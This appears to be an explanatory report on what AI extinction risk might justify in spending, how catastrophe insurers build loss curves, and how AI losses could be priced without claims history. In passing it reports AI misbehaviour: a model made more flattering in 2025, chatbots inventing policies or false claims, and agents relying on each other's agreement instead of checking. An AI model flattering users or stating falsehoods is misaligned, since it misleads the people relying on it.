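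She uses spending on asteroid defence, which also protects the whole planet, to test how much governments are willing to pay. She generously estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophic strike on its territory by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes from Jones. Her calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Counting only strikes large enough to threaten civilization raises the value to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

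People may care about extinction even if they spend little to prevent it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge. Another explanation, from Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who expect extinction become more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it.

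Free riding is also a weaker objection for a large country than for a small one. The break-even figure of 0.03 percentage points for $100 billion a year is based only on American lives, so the United States could gain from such a programme even if nobody else contributed. A country with a thousandth of the world's population would rarely benefit from paying alone. Some cooperation is also possible, as when Europe sent a spacecraft to study the results of the American asteroid defence test.

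### Guesswork about risk and safety

Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of extinction risk that run from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. A group of forecasters with strong records put the risk at 0.38%. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a 0.38% risk justifies no spending, while a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP.

Lashkari doubts that surveys can settle the matter. Answers depend on how the question is framed, people are overconfident, and critics of the largest survey say its questions reflect the viewpoint of those who already fear extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that calculations like Jones's simply assume that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals will harm people.

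A decision-maker who distrusts all the estimates can't set the risk to zero, because zero is also an estimate. One approach Lashkari raises is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. This favours high spending, but it makes the budget depend entirely on the most pessimistic plausible estimate. A break-even figure is more useful, because officials don't have to agree on the total before asking whether a particular programme is likely to lower the risk by 0.03 points.

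The right amount still depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. One sceptic, commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, argued that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year could do net harm. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, so spending on safety is hard to separate from the pace of development. If a larger safety budget also speeds up dangerous research, the risk of extinction, δ(x), could rise with spending, x, and the best amount to spend would be zero however much people feared extinction.

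Lowering the risk may also require society to wait longer for AI's benefits. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds a six-month pause to Jones's earlier model, which lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases it considers, the pause does more harm than good because it delays growth. The pause is worthwhile only when relative risk aversion is low and either people discount the future little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

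*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures what society gives up in computing power. It models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable AI. In the model, customers give up about two months' worth of services during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research, most heavily at the start. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. Taking the computing power from work on more capable AI instead can mean a smaller loss if customers would gain little from finishing that work sooner.

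Gan built these scenarios from people's judgements of the risk, so they are not evidence that safety research works this well. Gan's and Jones's assumptions differ widely. In Gan's model, giving up two months of services removes about a third or more of the risk, while in Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even effective spending on AI safety might save fewer lives than the same money would elsewhere. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's US output, about $29 trillion, would prevent 850,000 expected American deaths, at a cost of $34 million each. By US government estimates, the country's 2024 air quality standard for fine particles would prevent deaths for less than $300,000 each. AI safety spending would have to be more than 100 times as effective as Jones assumed to match that cost per death.

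If we count everyone in the world, the same spending would prevent about 24 times as many expected deaths, at roughly $1.4 million each, and would need to be only about five times as effective to close the gap. Cheap opportunities also run out, because a government can adopt a given pollution standard only once. It should take the cheapest measures first and can then fund AI safety, as long as each further project is still worth its cost to people who have already paid for the others. Lashkari estimates that the US currently spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, so spending 1% on AI safety would not be unprecedented.

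## How insurers build a loss curve

Car insurers can set prices from past claims because accidents happen every day. Hurricanes and earthquakes are too rare for that, so insurers use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate possible disasters and calculate what each would cost. A model may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), but it does not predict which of them will happen.

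### From an event to a claim

A model starts with a catalogue of events, each with a yearly rate. A rate of 0.01 means the modellers expect the event once a century on average. For a hurricane, the catalogue also gives the place of landfall, the direction of travel and the peak winds. The model uses these to calculate the wind speed at each insured address.

Estimating event rates requires judgement even for hurricanes, which have records going back to about 1850. Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) compares the methods of two leading firms, AIR and RMS. AIR estimated current rates using only past years when the Atlantic was warm. RMS blended several academic forecasts and gave more weight to those that fitted the previous five years. The *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from Verisk, the data company that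 owns AIR, draws on a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years.

The next input is the exposure, a list of what the insurer covers. For buildings, it includes the location, insured value, type of construction and age. If details are missing, the model fills them in with estimates, and the Lloyd's Market Association warns that the results then look as certain as they would with complete data. Models of cyberattacks must include data on which firms depend on the same cloud provider, because a shared failure is not confined to one region.

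A damage curve then converts the force of the event into the share of a building's value destroyed. Engineers derive these curves from structural studies and past claims. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* points out that neighbouring buildings can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so models include a range of possible damage around the average.

The spread of damage around the average matters in the last step, when the model applies each contract's terms. Suppose a storm hits 1,000 houses worth $400,000 each, and their owners bear the first $10,000 of any loss (illustrative figures). If the average damage is 2%, or $8,000, a calculation based on the average gives no claims. But if a fifth of the houses lose 10% of their value and the rest are unharmed, the insurer pays $30,000 on each of 200 houses, or $6 million.

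Contracts also have upper limits, and insurers pass some of their losses to reinsurers, the companies that insure them. Insurance News' *Credit ratings hold up under major catastrophe scenario* reports a test by the rating agency S&P in which the 50 largest insurers and reinsurers faced a severe year of natural disasters. Their combined loss was $430 billion before reinsurance and $225 billion after it.

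### A curve from five events

The model's output is a list of events with a rate and a loss for each. This illustrative list has only five.

| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Combined rate of losses at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.10 | $0.2 billion | 0.155 | 6 years |
| $10 billion | 0.04 | $0.4 billion | 0.055 | 18 years |
| $50 billion | 0.01 | $0.5 billion | 0.015 | 67 years |
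| $200 billion | 0.004 | $0.8 billion | 0.005 | 200 years |
| $1,000 billion | 0.001 | $1.0 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The third column adds up to $2.9 billion, the average annual loss. An insurer that covered all five events in full would need to collect this much a year just to pay claims in the long run.

Plotting the first column against the fourth gives the exceedance-probability curve, or loss curve. (A rate is not quite a probability, because an event can happen twice in a year. The chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−rate), which is 14.4% for a rate of 0.155 and almost the same as the rate for rarer events.)

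An insurer finds the 1-in-100 loss by adding up event rates, starting with the largest event, until the total passes 1%. The two largest events have a combined rate of 0.5%, and the $50 billion event brings the total to 1.5%, so the 1-in-100 loss is $50 billion. For the 1-in-250 loss, the total must pass 0.4%. The largest event has a rate of 0.1%, and the $200 billion event brings the total to 0.5%, so the 1-in-250 loss is $200 billion.

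With so few events, the curve rises in steps. The loss is $50 billion at 1 in 190 and $200 billion at 1 in 210. A real catalogue has more events, which smooths most of the steps, though the Lloyd's Market Association notes that large jumps remain at the far end, where there are few events.

The $1,000 billion event is larger than both the 1-in-100 and the 1-in-250 loss, yet it accounts for over a third of the average annual loss. An insurer's own records would probably not include it. A 25-year record has an 88% chance of containing neither of the two largest events, and the other three cost only $1.1 billion a year on average. An insurer relying on such a record could therefore underestimate its average loss by more than 60%.

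Contract terms can also hide how much the largest event contributes to economic losses. Suppose the contracts cover only the part of each loss between $10 billion and $50 billion. Insurers then pay nothing for the two smallest events and $40 billion for each of the other three, an average of $0.6 billion a year. The $1,000 billion event accounts for 34% of the average economic loss but only 7% of the average insured loss. Its victims, or their governments, bear the other $960 billion.

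### One event or a whole year

Insurers draw two versions of the curve. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the largest loss from a single event in a year exceeds a given amount. The aggregate curve gives the chance that the total loss from all events in the year exceeds that amount.

In the five-event example, the chance that a single event costs more than $10 billion is 1.5% a year. The chance that the year's total exceeds $10 billion is higher, at 1.9%, because a $10 billion event and a $2 billion event sometimes happen in the same year. The 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses are the same on both curves because one large event causes most of the loss in the worst years.

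The difference is much greater for frequent, moderate losses. Severe thunderstorms account for 40% of the average insured loss from natural catastrophes worldwide, more than hurricanes or earthquakes. Yet Verisk puts their average cost in 2025 at only $771 million per event. A hundred such storms in a year would cost $77 billion, but none would stand out on the occurrence curve. A series of medium-sized AI outages would have the same effect.

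### Why a probable maximum loss is not a maximum

A probable maximum loss (PML) is the loss on the curve at a chosen return period. In the example, it is $50 billion at 1 in 100 and $200 billion at 1 in 250. The name is misleading because losses can exceed the PML, and official descriptions can add to the confusion. NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of American state insurance regulators, calls it the "estimated maximum amount of loss a company could face", though it adds that the estimate depends on a return period.

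The probable maximum loss (PML) is a threshold that modellers expect losses to exceed in some years. A 1-in-100 loss has a 26% chance of being exceeded at least once in 30 years. The PML also covers only the risks included in its calculation. The Lloyd's Market Association compares each combination of region and hazard to a 100-sided die. An insurer that covers ten independent combinations has an almost 10% chance each year that losses from at least one will exceed its 1-in-100 level.

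The PML also does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If the largest event in the example cost $2,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, the average annual loss would rise from $2.9 billion to $3.9 billion, but the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses would not change.

Tail value at risk fills part of this gap by averaging the losses in the worst years. In the example, the worst 1% of years consists of 0.1% with a loss of $1,000 billion, 0.4% with $200 billion and 0.5% with $50 billion. The average is

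(0.1 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.5 × 50) ÷ 1 = $205 billion

which is four times the 1-in-100 loss. For the worst 0.4% of years it is $400 billion, twice the 1-in-250 loss. Some definitions average only the losses strictly above the chosen point, which gives $360 billion at 1 in 100. On a smooth curve the two definitions agree.

| Measure | Largest event costs $1,000 billion | Largest event costs $2,000 billion |
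|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $2.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 1-in-100 loss | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 1-in-250 loss | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Tail value at risk, worst 1% of years | $205 billion | $305 billion |
| Tail value at risk, worst 0.4% of years | $400 billion | $650 billion |

A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2009) recommends using tail value at risk alongside the PML. Tail value at risk reflects the size of the largest events, but it therefore depends on the part of the curve where the model is weakest. Like the PML, it is not a worst case, because it covers only the events in the catalogue. The Lloyd's Market Association says the only sensible answer for the true worst case is "total loss".

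### The return periods that regulators and rating agencies use

American regulators ask insurers to report their losses in the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500. Only the 1-in-100 figure affects how much capital they must hold, according to NAIC's *Calculation of Catastrophe Risk Charge RCAT* (2025). The regulators prefer the aggregate curve but allow the occurrence curve if the insurer uses it for its own risk management. Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that regulators added wildfire that spring to the hurricanes and earthquakes the capital charge already covered. The European Union's capital rules use the 1-in-200 figure.

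Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, look at several points on the curve. AM Best uses the 1-in-20, 1-in-100, 1-in-200 and 1-in-250 year losses, because a single point does not show what lies in the tail, according to a presentation on its method published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017). *The Critical Function of Stress Testing* (2024) describes how AM Best uses the same four levels to recalculate an insurer's score as if a disaster had just reduced its capital. AM Best also treats the PML as a starting point for discussion, according to its *A.M. Best Analysts* (2011). S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* compares reinsurers' capital with the total loss in a 1-in-250 year, and their profits with the total loss in a 1-in-10 year.

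For the five events, the American capital charge would reflect a loss of $50 billion. S&P would test capital against a loss of $200 billion, and the 1-in-500 loss that American insurers report would also be $200 billion. None of these measures would include the $1,000 billion event. A cut-off is reasonable for deciding how much capital one company should hold, since no insurer can prepare for every conceivable loss, but the loss at that cut-off is a poor guide to how bad a disaster could be for society.

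### The curve for natural catastrophes

Each year, Verisk publishes a worldwide curve for insured property losses from natural catastrophes, covering more than 120 countries and regions. The losses on the curve are totals for a whole year.

| Insured loss | 2021 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $87 billion | $171 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $176 billion | $309 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $285 billion | $477 billion |
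| 1 in 250 | $359 billion | $606 billion |

Verisk (2026) describes the average as a benchmark, not a prediction for any particular year. The United States accounts for $117 billion of that average.

This curve is much flatter than the one in the five-event example. Its 1-in-250 loss is 3.5 times the average, compared with 69 times in the example. Worldwide insurance combines many separate hazards, and a severe hurricane season in Florida rarely coincides with a major earthquake in Japan.

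Insurers benefit from spreading risk across regions because the regions seldom have their worst years together. Average losses can be added across regions, but adding 1-in-100 losses overstates the worldwide figure. For Verisk's five regions, the 1-in-100 losses add up to $694 billion, compared with $477 billion worldwide. Insurers would lose much of this benefit if one faulty AI model caused claims everywhere at once.

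Verisk estimates that insurance covers about 38% of the economic loss from natural catastrophes worldwide, which implies an average economic loss of around $450 billion a year. The next table shows each region's losses in its own 1-in-100 year.

| Region | Insured loss | Uninsured loss | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $433 billion | $384 billion | 53% |
| Europe | $101 billion | $357 billion | 22% |
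| Latin America | $67 billion | $137 billion | 33% |
| Asia | $58 billion | $358 billion | 14% |
| Oceania | $35 billion | $42 billion | 46% |

The gap between total and insured losses can be far wider in a single disaster. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, insurers paid less than $100 million of the roughly $12 billion loss. But two months earlier, insurers had covered roughly three-quarters or more of the damage from a record windstorm in Ireland.

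The uninsured figures are much less reliable than the insured ones. Verisk compares past insurance claims with published estimates of economic losses to find the share that was insured, then divides its insured curve by that share. It uses the same regional share for a 1-in-100 year as for an average one, although policy limits could leave a smaller share insured when losses are extreme. The shares are also unstable. Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) put Europe's insured share at 39%. A year later the estimate was 22%, so Europe's estimated average economic loss rose from $54 billion to $110 billion, while the insured loss rose only from $21 billion to $24 billion.

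### How well the models have done

Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, did more than any other event to persuade insurers to use catastrophe models. Modellers projected that it could cost insurers as much as $13 billion, according to the NAIC draft. Insurers that relied on their own claims history did not believe the figure. The final cost was $15.5 billion, and it helped to bankrupt several of them. The highest model projection was 16% too low, but what these insurers expected from their own records was much further off.

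Early models accounted poorly for the rise in prices after a disaster, when many people need builders and materials at once. The Lloyd's Market Association said in 2013 that records of this effect were scarce. Verisk now estimates that it adds 10% to average losses worldwide and could add 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100 hurricane in the United States.

A model can miss a disaster if its catalogue contains nothing similar. Commercial terrorism models, for example, appeared only after the September 11 attacks. They still depend heavily on expert judgement, because there have been too few attacks to establish how often they happen or how severe they could be. The gap is smaller for natural catastrophes, where Verisk models the types of event that accounted for 94% of reported insured losses between 2016 and 2025.

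Average losses are easier to test than extreme ones, and the older models seem to have underestimated them. Verisk estimated the average annual loss at $82 billion in 2020 and $87 billion in 2021, but insured losses have exceeded $100 billion in every year since 2020. Its estimate has since almost doubled, to $171 billion. Verisk estimates that property values grow about 7% a year, which would have raised $87 billion to about $122 billion by 2026. The rest of the increase must come mostly from changes to the models and wider coverage. If the new figure is right, the 2021 estimate was nearly 30% too low even after allowing for growth.

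The latest long-run average, $171 billion a year, is higher than insured losses over the past five years, which averaged $139 billion a year after adjustment for inflation and the growth of property. The higher figure could still be accurate, because a few very bad years account for much of a long-run average and the past five years may not have included one.

In 2025, the reinsurers that S&P Global Ratings follows lost about $14.5 billion to natural catastrophes, against a budget of $21.5 billion. It was their third year in a row within budget. This is only partly a success for the models. Frequent, moderate disasters now cost reinsurers less because, since 2023, they have made insurers bear more of each loss before reinsurance pays.

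The NAIC draft also warns that different models can give different results for the same property, and that a new version of one model can change its results dramatically. Hurricane and earthquake models are more consistent than the newer wildfire models, and methods for cyber risk vary considerably between firms.

No comparable test exists for the far end of the curve. Even a perfect 50-year record has an 82% chance of containing no 1-in-250-year loss, and the buildings at risk would have changed several times in that time. Verisk said that the 2025 Los Angeles fires, which cost insurers about $40 billion, fell within the range of its model, but this is a weak test because a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years will contain almost any fire that modellers can imagine. Some models can produce losses for return periods beyond one million years, but the Lloyd's Market Association advises placing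 very little confidence in results anywhere near that point.

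## Estimating AI losses without a claims history

Hurricane modellers work from a catalogue of storms, a list of insured buildings and decades of claims. Insurers of AI have no agreed catalogue of disasters with a yearly rate for each, and their exposure keeps changing. Business spending on the most advanced AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, and a firm's usage typically jumps when the firm moves from a pilot project to everyday use. A premium based on last year's usage may therefore be wrong before the policy expires.

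Claims data is the scarcest input for estimating AI losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that no systematic claims history exists for them. Some claims are also hard to find, because in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI. Old claims also quickly become less useful. The length of tasks that coding agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so by the end of a one-year policy they can handle tasks about eight times as long as at the start.

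Analysts therefore have to assemble an estimate from other evidence, beginning with records of what has gone wrong so far.

### Incidents and near misses

Public databases of AI incidents describe what happened but, as far as Trout and colleagues know, rarely if ever give the exact cost. Many lawsuits end in private settlements. Agents can also fail silently, running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

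Analysts can estimate the cost of an AI incident using data on older risks. For example, a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text exposes its owner to much the same damages as an employee who does so. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses cyber claims and other outside records to check the size of losses but not their frequency. That limit is sensible because the cost of a data breach doesn't show how often an AI agent will cause one.

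Near misses could help in estimating how often disasters will happen, since they are more common than disasters. If a firm has 50 near misses a year and one in 1,000 turns into a disaster, it should expect a disaster every 20 years (illustrative figures). But that ratio is a guess until some disasters have happened. Developers also have little reason to publicise failures that harmed nobody, and Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough.

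One index measures whether AI is going wrong less often per unit of use, much as road-safety officials count deaths per mile driven. Its incident measure averages media reports, lawsuits and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage measure combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending, which is given double weight. Both measures are set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 incidents had reached 3.8 and usage 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

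Trout and colleagues admit that this is weak evidence. The index has only three yearly data points, and some series have no data for 2023. It counts blocked content and banned accounts as incidents even if nobody was harmed, and it misses failures that businesses don't disclose. Most of the usage data describe consumers, not the firms that would buy insurance. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index and has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

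The one comparison that takes both numbers from the same company shows a smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, while the full index fell by an average of more than 50% a year. OpenAI may have become better at catching violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

Even a true fall of 80% would not be enough to determine what insurers should charge, because the index does not measure the size of losses. The loss per unit of use would rise if the average incident became more than five times as costly, which is possible. A well-known case from 2022 concerned a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented, whereas in 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, blaming false statements by Google's AI search feature for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts.

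### Scenarios and shared causes

Incident records contain no AI catastrophe, so analysts have to invent scenarios and estimate the losses from them. These estimates are hard to check, because even the cost of a real event can remain uncertain. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, even though the date and cause were known (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The estimate of the wider economic loss is even less precise, at "some tens of billions" of dollars for the United States alone.

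Trout also collected seven estimates of losses from a cyber catastrophe, which range from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of that gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Estimates from 2019 and 2023 put insured losses in the United States at $23.8 billion and $30 billion. Estimates from 2015 and 2023 put American economic losses over five years at $1.02 trillion and $1.1 trillion. The agreement between the last two figures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both come from Lloyd's scenarios and they describe different events, a blackout and the payment-system attack described earlier.

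AI loss scenarios must above all capture accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure (illustrative figures). If the failures are independent, the average annual loss is $100 million and the 1-in-100 loss is about $123 million. Now suppose the firms are split equally among three model providers, and the only losses come from provider faults. Each provider has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs every one of its customers $1 million. The average is still $100 million, but the 1-in-100 loss is $3.3 billion. The insurer would probably not see this risk in ten years of claims, because there is a 74% chance that no fault would occur in that time.

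Trout and colleagues describe several ways in which this could happen.

| Shared cause | How claims could arrive together | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | A fault or unwelcome change reaches every product built on the model | OpenAI made a model more flattering in 2025 and withdrew the change a week later |
| Cloud firms | An outage stops all the agents that run on one firm's computers | Three firms supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents use |
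| Popular applications | One bug affects all of a developer's customers | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's agent product that could expose customer data |
| Flaws common to the technology | Models from different developers share the same weakness | Demonstrations, but no major loss |
| Courts and lawmakers | One decision makes many firms liable | Unexpected legal changes helped bring parts of American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
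| Interacting agents | Agents respond to one another's errors and make them worse | Experiments and small public examples, but no catastrophic loss |

The figures on concentration are rough. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on the three largest model providers. Their figure of over 80% of deployments is therefore better read as an estimate of market share than as a measure of how many policies would incur losses at the same time.

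Some dependence is also less dangerous than it looks, because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it helps much less when nobody notices a wrong answer, and not at all when a court ruling applies to every provider.

Losses from interacting agents are the hardest to estimate, because testing each agent separately will not reveal them. In one experiment, two agents each correctly recognised a scam but then relied on each other's agreement instead of checking independently. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes through similar feedback. Trout and colleagues think at most 50 people in the world study such failures full-time. They think accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable if insurers exclude the worst of it, but expect that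 to change quickly.

### Test scores in place of claims

Tests of a particular AI system can supply some of the frequency data that claims would normally provide. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that amounts to

Premium = cost per incident × incidents per task × tasks per year × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's safeguards, the industry that uses it and accumulation risk. Suppose an agent handles 2 million customer requests a year, makes a costly mistake in one of every 100,000, and each mistake costs $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000. If good safeguards multiply it by 0.9, a risky industry by 1.2 and accumulation risk by 1.3, and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is $156,000. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

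Evaluators can estimate how often an AI agent makes mistakes by running it on realistic tasks. They can estimate how costly a mistake could be by red teaming, which means trying to make the agent fail as badly as possible. Both methods test the current version of the customer's system, whereas claims data reflect an average of older systems.

The failures that matter to insurers are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure by testing. An evaluator who ran this agent on 10,000 requests would have a 90% chance of seeing no costly mistakes. That result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be $3 million a year instead of $100,000. Red teaming has a similar limit because testers may not find the worst possible failure. Insurers also can't work out the adjustment for accumulation risk by testing one customer's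 system.

### From test scores to yearly damage

Test scores are even harder to interpret when the danger is that criminals will use the AI. An insurer needs to know how a more capable model would change the number and cost of attacks, and no claims data can show that. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose asking experts in a structured way. A companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to cyberattacks. Both papers appeared in December 2025 and came mainly from the research organisation SaferAI.

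The method splits yearly damage into four factors:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

| Factor (illustrative figures) | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 20% | 22% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 25 | 25% | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 40% | 40% |
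| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 10% | 11% |
| Yearly damage | $200 million | $462 million | 131% | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but together they more than double the damage. The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply. An attack usually has several stages and fails if any of them fails, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each stage. With five stages that each succeed 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each stage's chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

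Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. One pair of scenarios compares ransom attacks on small and large companies, and another compares sabotage of small and large infrastructure targets. For each scenario, the team first estimated the damage without AI, mostly using data from before attackers widely used it. One expert then reviewed each estimate.

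The team then linked each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They used Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts considered tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could complete them. Analysts can then update the risk estimate when a new model scores higher, without questioning the experts again.

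The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransom attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For every factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

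The team turned each answer into a probability distribution. For amounts such as the damage per success, the distribution has the mean

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where m is the best guess, and a and b are the ends of a range fitted to the expert's answers. If a is $1 million, m is $2 million and b is $15 million, the mean is $4 million. If b is $45 million, the mean is $9 million, although the best guess has not changed (again illustrative).

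Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals. Mixing experts' answers within a draw would average out much of that pessimism.

### What the models found

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

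In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. That AI could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Expected damage was higher still for a model able to complete every task. That case is probably the better guide now, because by April 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic had a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

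In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The AI estimators' rationale was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the method produced part of this reduction. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, while the AI estimators often produced narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean even if the typical value hardly changed.

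In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the results depended heavily on the choice of estimator. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound, so three factors that are each 54% too low reduce the total to a tenth. The human experts expected far larger increases in total damage, in places more than ten times as large.

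The human estimates also had a much heavier tail than the AI estimates. At least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean, so an insurer who based premiums on the typical outcome would charge too little. The human experts' tail grew heavier for more capable AI, as it should when people are judging something nobody has seen, but the AI estimators' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The AI estimators cost much less, but they seem weakest on the extreme losses that matter most to an insurer.

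Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their protection, both of which push the estimates up. But the models omit entirely new kinds of attack.

### Which inputs matter, and whether experts can judge them

The factor that contributes most to the increase in damage in one of the nine scenarios can be unimportant in another, though the number of attempts is never the largest contributor. All four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

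That result may understate the importance of the damage from each successful attack. Murray and colleagues accept that this damage probably has a heavy tail, and that people struggle to account for rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling those losses separately. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities such as damage, which has no fixed upper limit, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task.

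An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Murray and colleagues could not test calibration, so they checked whether the experts whose answers were furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts evidently adjusted their confidence much better than others, but the check measures agreement with the group, and the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave a figure with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

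Experts' forecasts of rare events take as long to test against experience as the far end of a loss curve does. Analysts could instead score experts on more common events, such as the number of ransom attacks next year, but an expert who predicts those well may still judge catastrophes poorly.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear insurers offer some evidence that people can price a rare disaster with very little data. In 1975 a report for the US government put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. A 1981 study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers were assuming about 1 in 400, a rate 50 times as high. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

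This may give the insurers too much credit. Premiums include a margin for profit, capital and uncertainty, so an accident frequency calculated from them can be higher than the one insurers believed. Insurers who charged more only because they knew so little would also have looked wise once the official estimate proved too low. And the comparison covers only the frequency of accidents. Insurers did not have to judge the full cost of the worst accident, because each policy limited what they would pay.

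There is better evidence that inspections helped. Nuclear insurers sent engineers to each site and charged more where they found problems. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with those of the government regulator and the industry's safety body. Testing AI systems before insuring them applies the same idea.

Reactors were also easier to learn about. A hundred of them running for 12 years provide 1,200 reactor-years of experience. The chance of no accident in that time is 5% if the true rate is one per 400 reactor-years, and 94% if it is one per 20,000. Insurers can therefore use the record to tell which estimate is wrong, provided the reactors stay much the same. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, use and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. The shorter cycle helps developers fix known faults, but insurers never collect 12 years of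 experience with the same system.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers, who model pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers took heavy losses from lockdowns they had not foreseen.

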